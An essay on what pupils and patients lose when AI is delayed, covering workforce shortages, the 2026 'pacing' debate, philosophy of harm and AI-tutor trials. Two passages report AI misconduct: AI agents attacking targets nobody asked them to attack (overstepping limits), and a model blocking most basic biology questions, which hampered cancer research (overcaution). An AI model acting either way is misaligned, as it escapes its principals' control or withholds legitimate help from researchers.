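# Delaying AI and the benefits forgone: tutors, medical assistants and the cost of waiting

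## What does it mean to delay AI, and what would people be waiting for?

Delaying AI means postponing the training of new AI systems or their release to users. Companies and governments usually do this to make the systems safer, or to find out whether they are safe. During the delay, people go without any benefits the systems would have brought them. Education and medicine are good fields for studying this loss because researchers in both have run experiments on whether AI helps its users.

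Imagine a twelve-year-old girl in a crowded primary school in sub-Saharan Africa who stopped following the lessons when her class began fractions. Her teacher has sixty other pupils and no time to go back, and her parents cannot pay for a tutor. An AI tutor on a shared tablet might find the step she gets wrong and explain it again in her own language. Now imagine a man in rural Ethiopia who has had a cough for three weeks. The nearest doctor is a day's journey away, and he does not know whether the cough will pass or is tuberculosis. An AI medical assistant, on his phone or used by a nurse at the local health post, could ask about fever and weight loss and tell him to make the journey now. It could also be wrong and lead him to stay at home. Both people are invented, but a great many people live in similar circumstances.

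### How many people are in their position

The world will need 50 million more teachers by 2030, 44 million in primary and secondary schools and 6 million in pre-primary schools. UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, published this projection in October 2026 with UNICEF, the International Labour Organization and a federation of teachers' unions (Xinhua, *Global demand for additional teachers projected at 50 mln by 2030*, 2026). UN News (2024) put the need in sub-Saharan Africa alone at 15 million and reported that larger classes are one effect of the shortage.

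*实现教育2030目标需新增5000万名教师* (穆, 2026), a China Education Daily article about a UNESCO brief, reports that 58% of the 50 million additional teachers needed to meet the Education 2030 goals, or 29 million, would only replace teachers who leave. The present workforce is 107 million. Pay and workload both affect whether teachers stay. On average, they work about 60 hours a week and spend 19 of those hours in front of a class. An AI tool that took over some of the marking might therefore help partly by keeping teachers in their jobs, and a trial that measured only pupils' test scores would miss that benefit.

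Estimates of the shortage of health workers differ by a factor of three. In *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes*, the World Health Organization projects a shortage of 11 million in 2030. It had lowered its projection from 18 million in 2016 to 10 million in 2022 before raising it again. In *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex*, Knight, Bienhoff and colleagues (2026) estimate shortages of 7.1 million doctors, 23.9 million nurses and midwives, and 3.4 million dentists and pharmacists. They measure these shortages against the lowest staffing with which a country could score 80 out of 100 on an index of effective health coverage. Since that standard comes from the countries that achieve the most with the fewest staff, an ordinary health system would probably need even more people.

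The threshold for doctors is 23.8 per 10,000 people, according to ICT&health's *Global health workforce still 34 million workers short* (2026). Knight and colleagues find 33.7 doctors per 10,000 people in the most developed group of countries and 3.8 in the least developed. The World Bank (2025) reports that 4.6 billion people lack access to essential health services.

These totals give a rough idea of how many people have a poor alternative to AI, but they don't measure how far an AI system would improve on that alternative. A chatbot cannot set a bone, give a vaccine or keep order in a class of sixty, and ICT&health points out that access to care still depends heavily on having enough trained people to deliver it.

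### Four kinds of delay

"Delay" can mean at least four things: a pause in training, the withholding of a finished model, a wait for a regulator, or slow adoption by schools and clinics. Each postpones different benefits, and arguments about what people lose by waiting often go wrong because they treat the four as the same.

A pause in training stops or slows work on the next frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Tutors and medical assistants already in use stay available, and their makers can keep adding lessons, languages and safety checks. A student who already has an AI tutor misses only the improvements a stronger model would have made possible, and only for as long as the pause delays them. A pause changes little for a student who has no tutor because her school has no tablets. But if each new generation of models makes a given level of ability cheaper,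 a pause would also delay when poor schools can afford it.

The larger losses from a training pause would probably come from delaying things that today's models cannot do at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) suggests that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, a leading AI company, and has an obvious interest in the forecast. But if it is even partly right, a year's pause could delay cures by a year, a far greater loss than a year of somewhat worse tutoring. The largest potential loss also has the weakest evidence behind it, because nobody can run a trial of a system that does not exist.

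A company can also finish a model and then hold it back, for instance because criminals could misuse it. Users then miss out from the first day of the delay, because the model is ready to use. This loss is easier to estimate than the loss from a training pause, since the company can test the finished model against the one its customers already have. Both delays can happen at once, as in November 2026, when Anthropic put off training its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models.

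Waiting for a regulator usually delays one product for one use. A firm generally needs a medical regulator's permission to sell software that diagnoses tuberculosis from X-rays, but generally not to offer a general-purpose chatbot that answers a worried man's questions at home. While the regulator examines the specialised tool, the man may well use the chatbot, which no regulator has examined for that purpose. The wait delays any added benefit from the specialised tool but does not keep him from using AI.

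AI also changes faster than political institutions act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens these institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. A regulator that spends two years reviewing a system may approve a version that its maker has already replaced.

Uptake can be slow without anyone deciding to delay it. Schools and clinics do not use tools that are already on the market because they lack electricity, money, training or trust. In a five-year health plan that the World Bank helped to launch, Ethiopia promised to equip at least 40% of its primary health centres with digital tools for clinical care and staff management. If it only just meets that target, 60% will still lack them. Elsewhere the delay is deliberate. Education International, the federation of teachers' unions, reported in November 2026 that unions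 in the United States had condemned what it called Google's attempt to force AI into schools. It said educators and parents must keep the right to decide whether AI belongs in classrooms. Slow uptake is not always a loss, because a teacher who turns down a bad tool spares her pupils harm.

These delays overlap, which affects any estimate of the harm a pause would do. Suppose the man's health post will get its first working computer in 2029. If a medical model comes out in July 2027 instead of January, he loses nothing, because the health post couldn't have used it before 2029 anyway. A well-equipped city hospital that would have installed the model in its first week loses the full six months. A delay at the frontier is therefore likely to affect people who already have decent care and schools first. For people with the worst alternatives, slow uptake may be the longer wait, and ending a pause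 would not shorten it.

### How researchers measure what people would gain

Economists would describe the girl's missed lessons as an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. If an education ministry spends a year checking an AI tutor, the opportunity cost is what pupils would have learned from it in that time. Launching at once also has an opportunity cost, because the ministry gives up the chance to fix faults before children encounter them. The forgone benefit is the good a system would have done during the delay. The cost of delay is the forgone benefits minus the harms that the delay avoided.

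Both depend on the baseline, which is what people would have without the AI system, whether that is a doctor, a web search or nothing. A medical assistant that is right eight times in ten is worse than a doctor who is right nine times in ten, but it helps a patient who would otherwise guess.

The baseline can also change while people wait. According to *Examining the supply and need of health workforce in Ethiopia*, the country had 14,222 of the 24,380 non-specialist doctors it needed in 2024. The study projects that the supply of these doctors will rise from 58% of the need to 90% by 2030, while the shortage of nurses will grow from 36,773 to 45,555. An assistant that stands in for a missing doctor could thus do less good in Ethiopia in 2030 than in 2024, while one that takes work off nurses could do more.

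The worldwide baseline for health care is improving slowly. The World Bank's *Tracking Universal Health Coverage (UHC)* (2025) scores coverage of essential health services at 71 out of 100 in 2023, up from 54 in 2000, and projects only 74 by 2030 on current trends. According to WHO figures, just three of those 17 points were gained after 2015.

Researchers prefer to measure what a tool adds to the baseline with a randomised trial, which assigns people or groups by chance to get the tool or not. A district might draw lots to decide which 50 of its 100 schools receive an AI tutor this year. If pupils in those schools score higher in June than pupils in the others, by more than luck would explain, the tutor is very likely the reason, because the draw made the two groups alike in other respects. Without the draw, the keenest schools would probably have signed up first, and they might have done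 better anyway.

Trials use different tests, so researchers often convert the gains into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. On a test with an SD of 15 points, a gain of 0.2 SD is 3 points. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of about 58% of it.

Many people who receive a tool never use it, so careful trials report an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect on everyone offered the tool, whether or not they used it. If a school offers an AI tutor to 100 pupils, and 40 use it and gain 10 points each while the other 60 gain nothing, the intention-to-treat effect is 4 points. A ministry needs this figure more than the 10-point one because it can offer every child a tutor but cannot make every child use it. Multiplying 10 points by every pupil in the country would make the estimated benefit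 lost to delay two and a half times too high.

### The dispute of 2026

The argument over delay became a public dispute in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow how quickly it makes models more capable. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He used "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He did not ask for a halt to training.

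Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call, as TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported. President Trump rejected it, saying the United States must stay ahead of China, and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race among companies is dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He also noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race.

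Another objection, that slowing down has victims too, does concern the girl and the man with the cough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it in a 2026 paper on how long people now alive should be willing to wait for AI that surpasses them. Amodei concedes the point, writing that a failure to build AI "deprives humanity of benefits". He recalls a father who died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

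Amodei replies that researchers could now put the extra time to good use. On this account, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. An extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend). Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on both what people do with the time and what benefits they would otherwise have had.

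Deciding whether to delay AI means comparing what people lose by waiting with what they lose by not waiting, but these losses are not measured in the same units. Missing a year's progress in mathematics is a modest harm that trials can measure. An AI catastrophe would be far worse, but estimates of its probability rest largely on judgement. Between these extremes are the ordinary harms from systems released too soon, such as a wrong diagnosis or a pupil who stops thinking for herself.

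## Is withholding a benefit a harm?

People who say that delaying AI harms pupils and patients usually rely on an argument like this one.

1. Some people are badly off now. The man with the cough lives a day's journey from a doctor.
2. An AI system would make them better off than they are at their baseline.
3. Somebody's decision keeps the system from them for a time.
4. The decision therefore leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
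5. To harm people is to leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

The argument that delaying an AI system harms people has three steps: the system would help them, the decision to delay keeps it from them, and keeping a benefit from someone harms them. Trials can show whether the first is true. The second depends on the facts of each delay. A health post with no computer, for example, may go without the system either way. The third is a matter of how we define harm, which philosophers have argued about for decades.

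### The comparative account of harm

On the counterfactual comparative account of harm, an event harms a person if she would have been better off had it not happened, and the size of the harm is how much better off she would have been. Suppose a regulator holds back an AI medical assistant for a year. The assistant would have spotted a man's tuberculosis in time for him to live to 70, but without it nobody does, and he dies at 45. On this account, the regulator's decision harmed him by depriving him of 25 years of life.

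Harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, not worse off than they were before. If a nurse throws away a patient's antibiotics, the patient stays exactly as ill as he was, but nearly everyone would say that she harmed him. A definition based on how he was before would wrongly count this as no harm. It would also count no harm to a girl who cannot do fractions in January and still cannot do them in June, while the education ministry spends the spring checking an AI tutor.

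The comparative account has trouble with other cases. If a gunman stops a surgeon from removing a burst appendix and the patient dies, the account correctly implies that the gunman harmed the patient. But suppose a scientist retires at 60 to grow roses, when one more year of work would have given her a cure for a cancer that goes on to kill thousands of strangers. They would have been better off had she stayed, so the account implies that her retirement harmed every one of them, which hardly anyone believes. *Doing Away with Harm* (Bradley 2012) gives a smaller example in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than he would have been, but it sounds wrong to say that Batman harmed him.

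An agency that keeps a medicine off the market falls somewhere between the gunman and the scientist. The company wants to sell the drug and patients want to take it, but the agency asks for another year of data, and some patients die who would have lived. The agency stands between two willing parties, as the gunman does, but it acts under a public law meant to protect those same patients from drugs that don't work. If the company itself shelves the drug because the profits look small, the patients still die, but nobody has blocked a sale that both sides wanted.

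The definition can also miss harms. Suppose that a health ministry and a medical regulator each refuse to allow the man's AI assistant, and that either refusal would have been enough to block it. If only one of them had agreed, he would still have gone without, so neither seems to have harmed him. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that several acts can together harm a person even when none of them does so alone. Delays to AI often overlap like this, so anyone estimating their effects needs to consider the decisions together as well as individually.

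### Hurting people and failing to help them

Most people think it is worse to push a man into a river than to fail to pull him out. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people. Foot argued that the driver may pass one other person who needs rescue, but may not run over someone lying in the road. In both cases five people live and one dies, and the one who dies loses just as much, so the comparative account cannot explain the difference. Delaying AI is much easier to justify if it is like driving past someone than if it is like running someone over.

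Readers of Bostrom's 2026 paper argued online about whether withholding a benefit is a harm. One held that anyone who stopped a cure from being developed in time to save him would have harmed him, and that he would still be dead if this were called a forgone benefit. A critic replied that a patient can sue the factory whose fumes gave him cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure or the agency that refused her a grant. The first reader answered that a government that forbids companies to speed up medical research is using force, like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head, whereas the scientist merely declines to contribute. The critic responded that a surgeon who abandons a patient halfway through an operation also harms the patient, without using force.

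The critic is right that harm doesn't require force. The surgeon who walks out does harm because he took on a duty when he made the first cut, and because the patient gave up other chances of help by relying on him. But the gunman still seems to do something worse than fail to help. Matthew Hanser's *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People from Being Saved* (1999) argues that stopping a rescue is a separate category. Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) gives weight to who is providing the help. A doctor who stops giving treatment that depends on her own continuing effort may be letting a patient die, while an intruder who switches off the patient's ventilator kills him.

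How this distinction applies to AI depends on who delays it and how. A company that decides not to train a model is declining to build, much like the scientist with her roses. A company that finishes a model and keeps it back is withholding its own help, though this is harder to excuse when the model is ready and sharing it would cost little. A government that forbids a willing company to offer a medical assistant to willing patients is blocking a provider. A company that switches off an assistant after clinics have relied on it to send their night staff home is closer to the surgeon who walks out.

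Blocking a provider can still be right. The gunman example leaves out everyone except the surgeon and his patient. Suppose gas is leaking into the operating theatre, and a spark from the surgeon's instruments could blow up the ward. If somebody stops the operation, the patient will die, but stopping it is probably right. The critic made the same point about AI, saying that the argument for speed assumes a cure comes without serious dangers to others, which is what people disagree about. The first reader conceded that his case for acceleration depended largely on the risk being low. If a delay harms someone, that is a reason against it, but a large enough danger could outweigh that reason.

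### Claims on inventions, and causes of death

Another objection is that nobody has a right to an invention that doesn't exist, so the man with the cough cannot demand that a stranger spend her life building him a medical assistant. The critic in the online exchange made an exception only for work that public money had already paid for.

But a person with no claim on a giver can still have a complaint against someone who intercepts the gift. If a charity leaves a food parcel for a hungry family and a thief takes it from the doorstep, the thief has harmed the family, even though the charity owed them nothing. Harm also doesn't always require a claim. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), separated harm as a setback to someone's interests from harm as a wrong done to them. A shopkeeper who loses her customers to a better shop suffers a setback, though nobody has wronged her. A delay can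 likewise set back the man's interests without violating his rights, which makes the delay easier to justify but doesn't reduce his loss. The objection is stronger against claims about systems that nobody has built, because there is no benefit to intercept yet and there may never be one.

The critic eventually accepted that people who die for want of a cure suffer a harm, but held that the disease is responsible for it and not the person who slowed the research. But a death can have more than one cause. Tuberculosis kills the patient, and a regulator's delay in approving a cure can contribute to the death. Similarly, if someone steals an ambulance and the patient waiting for it dies of a heart attack, the thief shares responsibility. The lack of a legal remedy is also weak evidence for the critic's view, because legislators generally cannot be sued for the effects of a bad law, however many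 people it kills.

Distance does matter, though, because many steps separate a pause in training from a death in rural Ethiopia. A company must build the model, the model must turn out to be good at diagnosis, it must reach the health post, the man must consult it, and he must then get treatment that works. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The expected loss from preventing the model is then about a third of what it would be if the man's rescue were certain. Blocking a finished assistant already installed at the health post does far more harm on average, because most of the steps have already happened.

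The critic also objected to the word "harm". People expect a stronger justification from someone who hurts others than from someone who fails to prevent a hurt. Calling regulation harmful therefore treats rapid release as the normal course of events and any departure from it as needing a special defence. "Cost" implies this less strongly. The choice of word doesn't change estimates of what a delay does, since the man loses 25 years either way, but it matters a great deal when deciding whom to blame. A large estimated loss is not enough to show that anyone is to blame for it.

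### Victims without names

Suppose an AI medical assistant wrongly tells a man to stay at home, and he dies. His family can find the advice on his phone, take the story to a reporter and hire a lawyer. If he dies because the assistant was released a year late, nobody will learn that it would have saved him. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), Tristan Harris explains that those who want AI to advance as fast as possible speak of an "invisible graveyard" of such people.

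There is good evidence that people respond more to victims they can identify. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, paid people $5 to complete a survey and then invited them to donate to a charity. People gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, but only $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. People also tend to judge harm from an action more severely than harm from inaction. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, found that people hesitated to give a hypothetical child a vaccine that could itself kill, even when the disease was much more likely to kill the child. Drug regulators face similar pressure, since the public more readily blames them for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one.

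People do not always give forgone benefits too little weight. Harris, who lost his mother to cancer, thinks the promise of a cure is so powerful because almost everyone knows somebody who died of the disease. It kills nearly 10 million people a year, according to the Center for Humane Technology discussion. His guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky, argues that companies are using a false promise to justify a dangerous race. A cure that nobody has invented can attract a lot of sympathy, and no trial can yet disprove it. The people who would die in a future AI catastrophe can't be identified yet either. The bias probably leads people to give too much weight to the visible faults of products in use, and too little to the products' missing benefits and to disasters that have never happened.

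### The reversal test

People may also discount a forgone benefit simply because they are used to living without it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect this status quo bias. If someone thinks that raising a quantity would be bad, the test is to ask her whether lowering it would be bad too. The paper's example is human intelligence. If she says yes, she must think that the present level is about as good as any. That would be a coincidence, and Bostrom and Ord say it is up to her to explain it.

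The same test works for the length of a safety review. Suppose a regulator takes 12 months to review AI tools that diagnose tuberculosis, and an official opposes cutting this to six. If he would also oppose extending it to 18, he should explain why 12 is better than either. He may have a good reason, such as that a standard course of treatment lasts about six months and the reviewers need another six to see which patients relapse. If his only reason is that reviews have always taken a year, he is probably attached to the status quo.

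Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people take a safe treatment that cancels its effect. When the chemical later disappears, the treatment leaves them cleverer than they were originally. Few would want to undo this gain, which suggests that they had no good reason to oppose greater intelligence in the first place. A similar case for AI would be an assistant that health posts have used for years until a storm knocks it out. Anyone who would hurry to restore it but would have blocked its introduction seems inconsistent. A fair reply is that years of use would have shown whether the assistant was safe, and a regulator looking at a new one lacks that evidence.

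Bostrom and Ord accept that the risks of a change, and the money and effort it takes, can be good reasons to keep things as they are. Their test also doesn't count against somebody who wants AI to advance more slowly than it does now, since she isn't defending the present pace. The test is harder to answer for a company that opposes any slowdown but would also refuse to go faster by skipping its safety testing, because the company has to explain why the speed it has chosen is the right one.

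### Can precaution forbid waiting?

Many people would answer the argument about forgone benefits with the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that society should guard against serious dangers before anyone has proved them real. The strong version forbids an activity that might do serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe.

Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this version forbids every option, including doing nothing. It forbids the ministry to introduce the AI tutor, which might teach the girl mistakes or weaken her ability to think for herself. It also forbids the ministry to withhold the tutor, because without it she might never catch up and might leave school early. Sunstein thinks people miss this problem because they look at only some of the dangers, usually the new and vivid ones. One of his examples is nuclear power. A country that bans it to avoid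 an accident may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people too. The investor Marc Andreessen also attacked the principle over nuclear power in a 2023 manifesto, and AI for Less Suffering publishes extracts from it.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that hardly anyone holds the strong version. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. That rule lets a ministry act on incomplete evidence but doesn't require it to ban anything. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds a consistency condition, which rules out any precaution that the same principle would also condemn. A year-long ban on AI tutors would fail that test if the principle also condemned the ban because of the lessons students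 would miss.

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends a narrower rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks this is reasonable when nobody has reliable probabilities, some options could have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. The last condition clearly fails for tutors and medical assistants. The man with the cough cares very much about getting a diagnosis instead of guessing. The rule fits an AI catastrophe better, and Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes. Even then, someone who expects to die soon without new medicine may care a great deal about the gains.

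### A cancer patient's choice, and the charge of murder

Emma Pierson, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, hopes for delays to AI despite her own high risk of cancer. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, she writes that she carries a mutation that gives women a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40. Surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. Amodei, who once advised her on how to enter the field, has predicted that AI could cut deaths from cancer by 95%.

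Part of her case is that cancer patients may lose less from a delay than opponents of delay think. AI learns fastest where it can experiment freely, as in chess. Data on cancer come from laboratory work and clinical trials, which take time however capable the software is. She also thinks researchers aren't yet making full use of the AI they already have. These points challenge the second step of the argument, that the system would make people better off, at least for models whose main promise is a quick cure.

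Pierson would welcome more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only effect. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she would accept a longer wait to give society time to deal with the effects on jobs, inequality, surveillance and war. She can accept the risk of waiting for herself, but not on behalf of another woman with her mutation who would rather hurry. Her essay does counter the suspicion that supporters of delay are risking only other people's lives.

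She also gives an example of haste that kept a benefit from people. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the company feared that somemight use it to make biological weapons, so it blocked answers to most basic biology questions. The Atlantic reports that this made the model less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models. Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic shut it down. Better preparation might have given cancer researchers a useful model sooner.

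Ravi Kumar S, who heads the technology-services company Cognizant, took the other side in a September 2026 opinion article in TIME, *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026). His company has a commercial interest because it helps other businesses use AI. He opposes slowing the frontier but still wants governments to steer how people use AI. Earlier that month, TIME's *Why Cognizant CEO Ravi Kumar S Wants to Tax AI Use* (2026) reported his view that AI should amplify human labour, not eliminate it.

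Andreessen goes much further, declaring in his manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths the missing AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). 404 Media said he was attacking a straw man. Another writer in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. The straw-man reply is less convincing now, because in December Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. A pause that broad would probably delay some medical uses, even if nobody intended it to.

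For the claim about lives to be true, every slowdown would have to cause more deaths than it prevented. Some would cause no deaths, such as a six-month delay to a model that the man's health post cannot run until 2029. Others might prevent a disaster. The charge of murder requires more than lost lives, because murder normally means unlawfully killing someone with the intention of killing or seriously injuring them. An official who knew that a cure worked and kept it from patients so that they would die might deserve to be called a murderer. A legislator who votes for a pause in the hope of saving lives does not, even if she expects some patients to die waiting. Governments that raise a speed limit also expect more deaths, and even people who think them reckless rarely call them murderers.

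If Andreessen dropped the requirement of intention and counted anyone who could have saved a life with AI, but didn't, as a murderer, he would have to include an investor who funded a video game instead of a medical assistant. He would also have to include a company that rushed out an assistant whose bad advice killed a patient, when another month of testing would have exposed the fault.

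## What do pupils gain from AI tutors?

Much of the hope for AI tutors goes back to the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that pupils with their own human tutor scored two standard deviations (SD) above pupils in ordinary classes. Later trials found much smaller gains. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of human tutoring at about 0.3 SD, which is still one of the largest effects of anything schools do. Intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil per year, so most schools cannot pay for it. The AI tutor that Oreopoulos and Low tested costs about $15.

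Most trials of AI tutors have found gains between roughly zero and 0.36 standard deviations. In one experiment, pupils who used AI learned less than those who didn't.

### Six weeks in Nigeria and eight in Sierra Leone

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. The researchers offered an after-school English course to first-year pupils, most of them about 15, at nine state senior secondary schools. About half wanted to join, and the researchers drew lots among them. The 657 winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied an opening prompt that set Copilot up as a tutor, then walked around the room keeping pupils on task. The 671 pupils who lost the draw had only their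 ordinary lessons.

On a written test at the end, the winners scored 0.31 SD higher. Some of the questions were about AI and basic computing. On the English questions alone, the gain was 0.23 SD. The winners also scored 0.21 SD higher on their schools' English exam, which covered the whole year's work. That is probably the most convincing of the three results, because nobody had written the exam with the course in mind.

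Only 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the researchers' test, and this gap can distort the comparison if, for example, weaker pupils were the ones who stayed away. De Simone and colleagues still found a gain when they recalculated the effect under pessimistic assumptions about the missing pupils. The result also depends heavily on one school that supplied a third of the sample. Without it, the overall gain falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD.

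The winners had up to 18 hours of extra English, so some of their gain may have come from the extra time rather than the chatbot. Extra time is a less likely explanation for the results in Sierra Leone, where AI replaced ordinary lessons. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial there with 1,763 pupils at 12 junior secondary schools. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. They randomly chose half of the maths classes in each school and grade. For eight weeks, teachers in those classes were to spend half of their lessons on Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini chatbot. The teacher introduced a topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. Teachers in the other classes had the same training but taught as usual.

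Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations (SD) higher than the comparison group, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, so the true effect could be tiny or almost twice the estimate. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

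The gains went mostly to stronger pupils. The estimated effect rose by 0.195 SD for every SD a pupil started above the average. A pupil who started one SD above average therefore gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below gained about 0.06. De Simone and colleagues also found larger gains in Nigeria among stronger pupils and those from better-off homes. Some of the poorer pupils had hardly used a computer before. The Sierra Leone researchers suspect that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation hold pupils back. A child who reads slowly will struggle with a tutor that teaches in writing.

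An earlier trial in Ghana also found a large effect. Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor that pupils used in two school sessions a week. Oreopoulos and Low report its effect as 0.36 standard deviations.

### How six weeks became two years

The World Bank's blog post *From chalkboards to chatbots* equated the Nigerian result with "nearly two years of typical learning in just six weeks". Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) put the gain in Sierra Leone at 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning, and at 1.8 to 2.5 years for classes that reached the target of 12 hours with Gemini.

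Researchers convert a test-score gain into years of schooling by dividing it by a pupil's typical gain in a year of ordinary schooling. If the Nigerian gain of 0.31 SD is worth two years, a normal year is worth about 0.155 SD. The Sierra Leone figures imply a normal year of between 0.15 and 0.21 SD. In a school system where pupils typically gain 0.3 SD a year, the Nigerian result would count as about one year instead of two. A large number of "years" can therefore mean that the tool taught a lot, that ordinary lessons teach very little, or both.

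The conversion exaggerates the gains from short trials because it compares different kinds of learning. A test at the end of a six-week course mostly covers what the course taught, and pupils take it before they have had much time to forget. The World Bank's yearly figure comes from a method developed by the economists David Evans and Fei Yuan, who compared the literacy of adults with more and less schooling. Those adults had had years to forget what they learned. The claim of nearly two years also uses the overall score of 0.31 SD, which includes questions about AI, and it is hard to say how much pupils would typically learn about AI in a year.

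The calculation can become badly unreliable when extended to a full school year. De Simone and colleagues estimated that each session a pupil attended added 0.031 SD. Two sessions a week for 36 weeks would therefore add about 2.2 SD (72 × 0.031). At 0.155 SD per year of schooling, one year of after-school classes would be worth 14 years of schooling. Allowing for absences, they put the gain at 1.2 to 1.55 SD, or eight to ten years. All of these estimates assume that later sessions add as much as earlier ones, but the trial ended after twelve sessions.

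### Two years with Khanmigo

Khan Academy, which offers free lessons and exercises online, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. It asks questions and gives hints instead of answers. Oreopoulos and Low tested it for two school years in daily remedial maths sessions at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to practise on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other maths software without an AI tutor.

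The gain averaged about 0.06 SD per school year across the two years and was 0.08 SD in the second year alone. The two-year average narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. These figures include pupils who left the remedial sessions after catching up and so stopped using the program. The estimated gain for a pupil who stayed for the whole second year was 0.14 SD.

Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo, but few used it much. The median pupil messaged it on a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. One pupil asked for an essay on the history of pizza, and another wanted the answer to a question he had already got wrong because he saw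 no point in redoing it.

Khanmigo probably added little to the gains from ordinary Khan Academy practice. Pupils gained about 0.007 SD per hour on the platform. An earlier study of Khan Academy without AI, by Eames and colleagues, found 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used it most effectively. Among the Tennessee pupils with access to Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills made more progress, but chatting more made no difference once the researchers accounted for mastery. The trial could not isolate Khanmigo's effect, because no group used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off.

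*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) compared pupils who had AI support on a maths platform with pupils who used the same software without it. The study covered more than 6,000 pupils in one district. The AI helped pupils recover from mistakes in fewer attempts, but they spent longer on each question and tried fewer of them. A week later, the most promising sign of better learning was a marginal gain among pupils who had AI support and had to master each exercise before moving on.

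Many schools already have practice software. If their pupils kept using it while they waited for an AI tutor, they would lose only the tutor's added benefit during the delay, which may have been close to nothing in Tennessee.

### University students

The trials with university students found larger effects than the Tennessee trial. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The instructors designed their own AI tools. Some built coaches that answered questions with more questions, while others had students negotiate with simulated businesspeople. The researchers randomly assigned each class to get its tools immediately or a term later.

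Most of the exams were on paper, with an invigilator and no AI. Li and colleagues compared each class with its own results from earlier years and found a gain of 0.32 SD (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). An analysis by class instead of by student gave 0.26 SD. Attendance, other measures of engagement and students' ratings of their courses didn't detectably improve. The trial was too small to show which tools worked best. Many instructors had built tools for exam practice, which was what students most often said they valued, so part of the gain may reflect better preparation for those particular exams.

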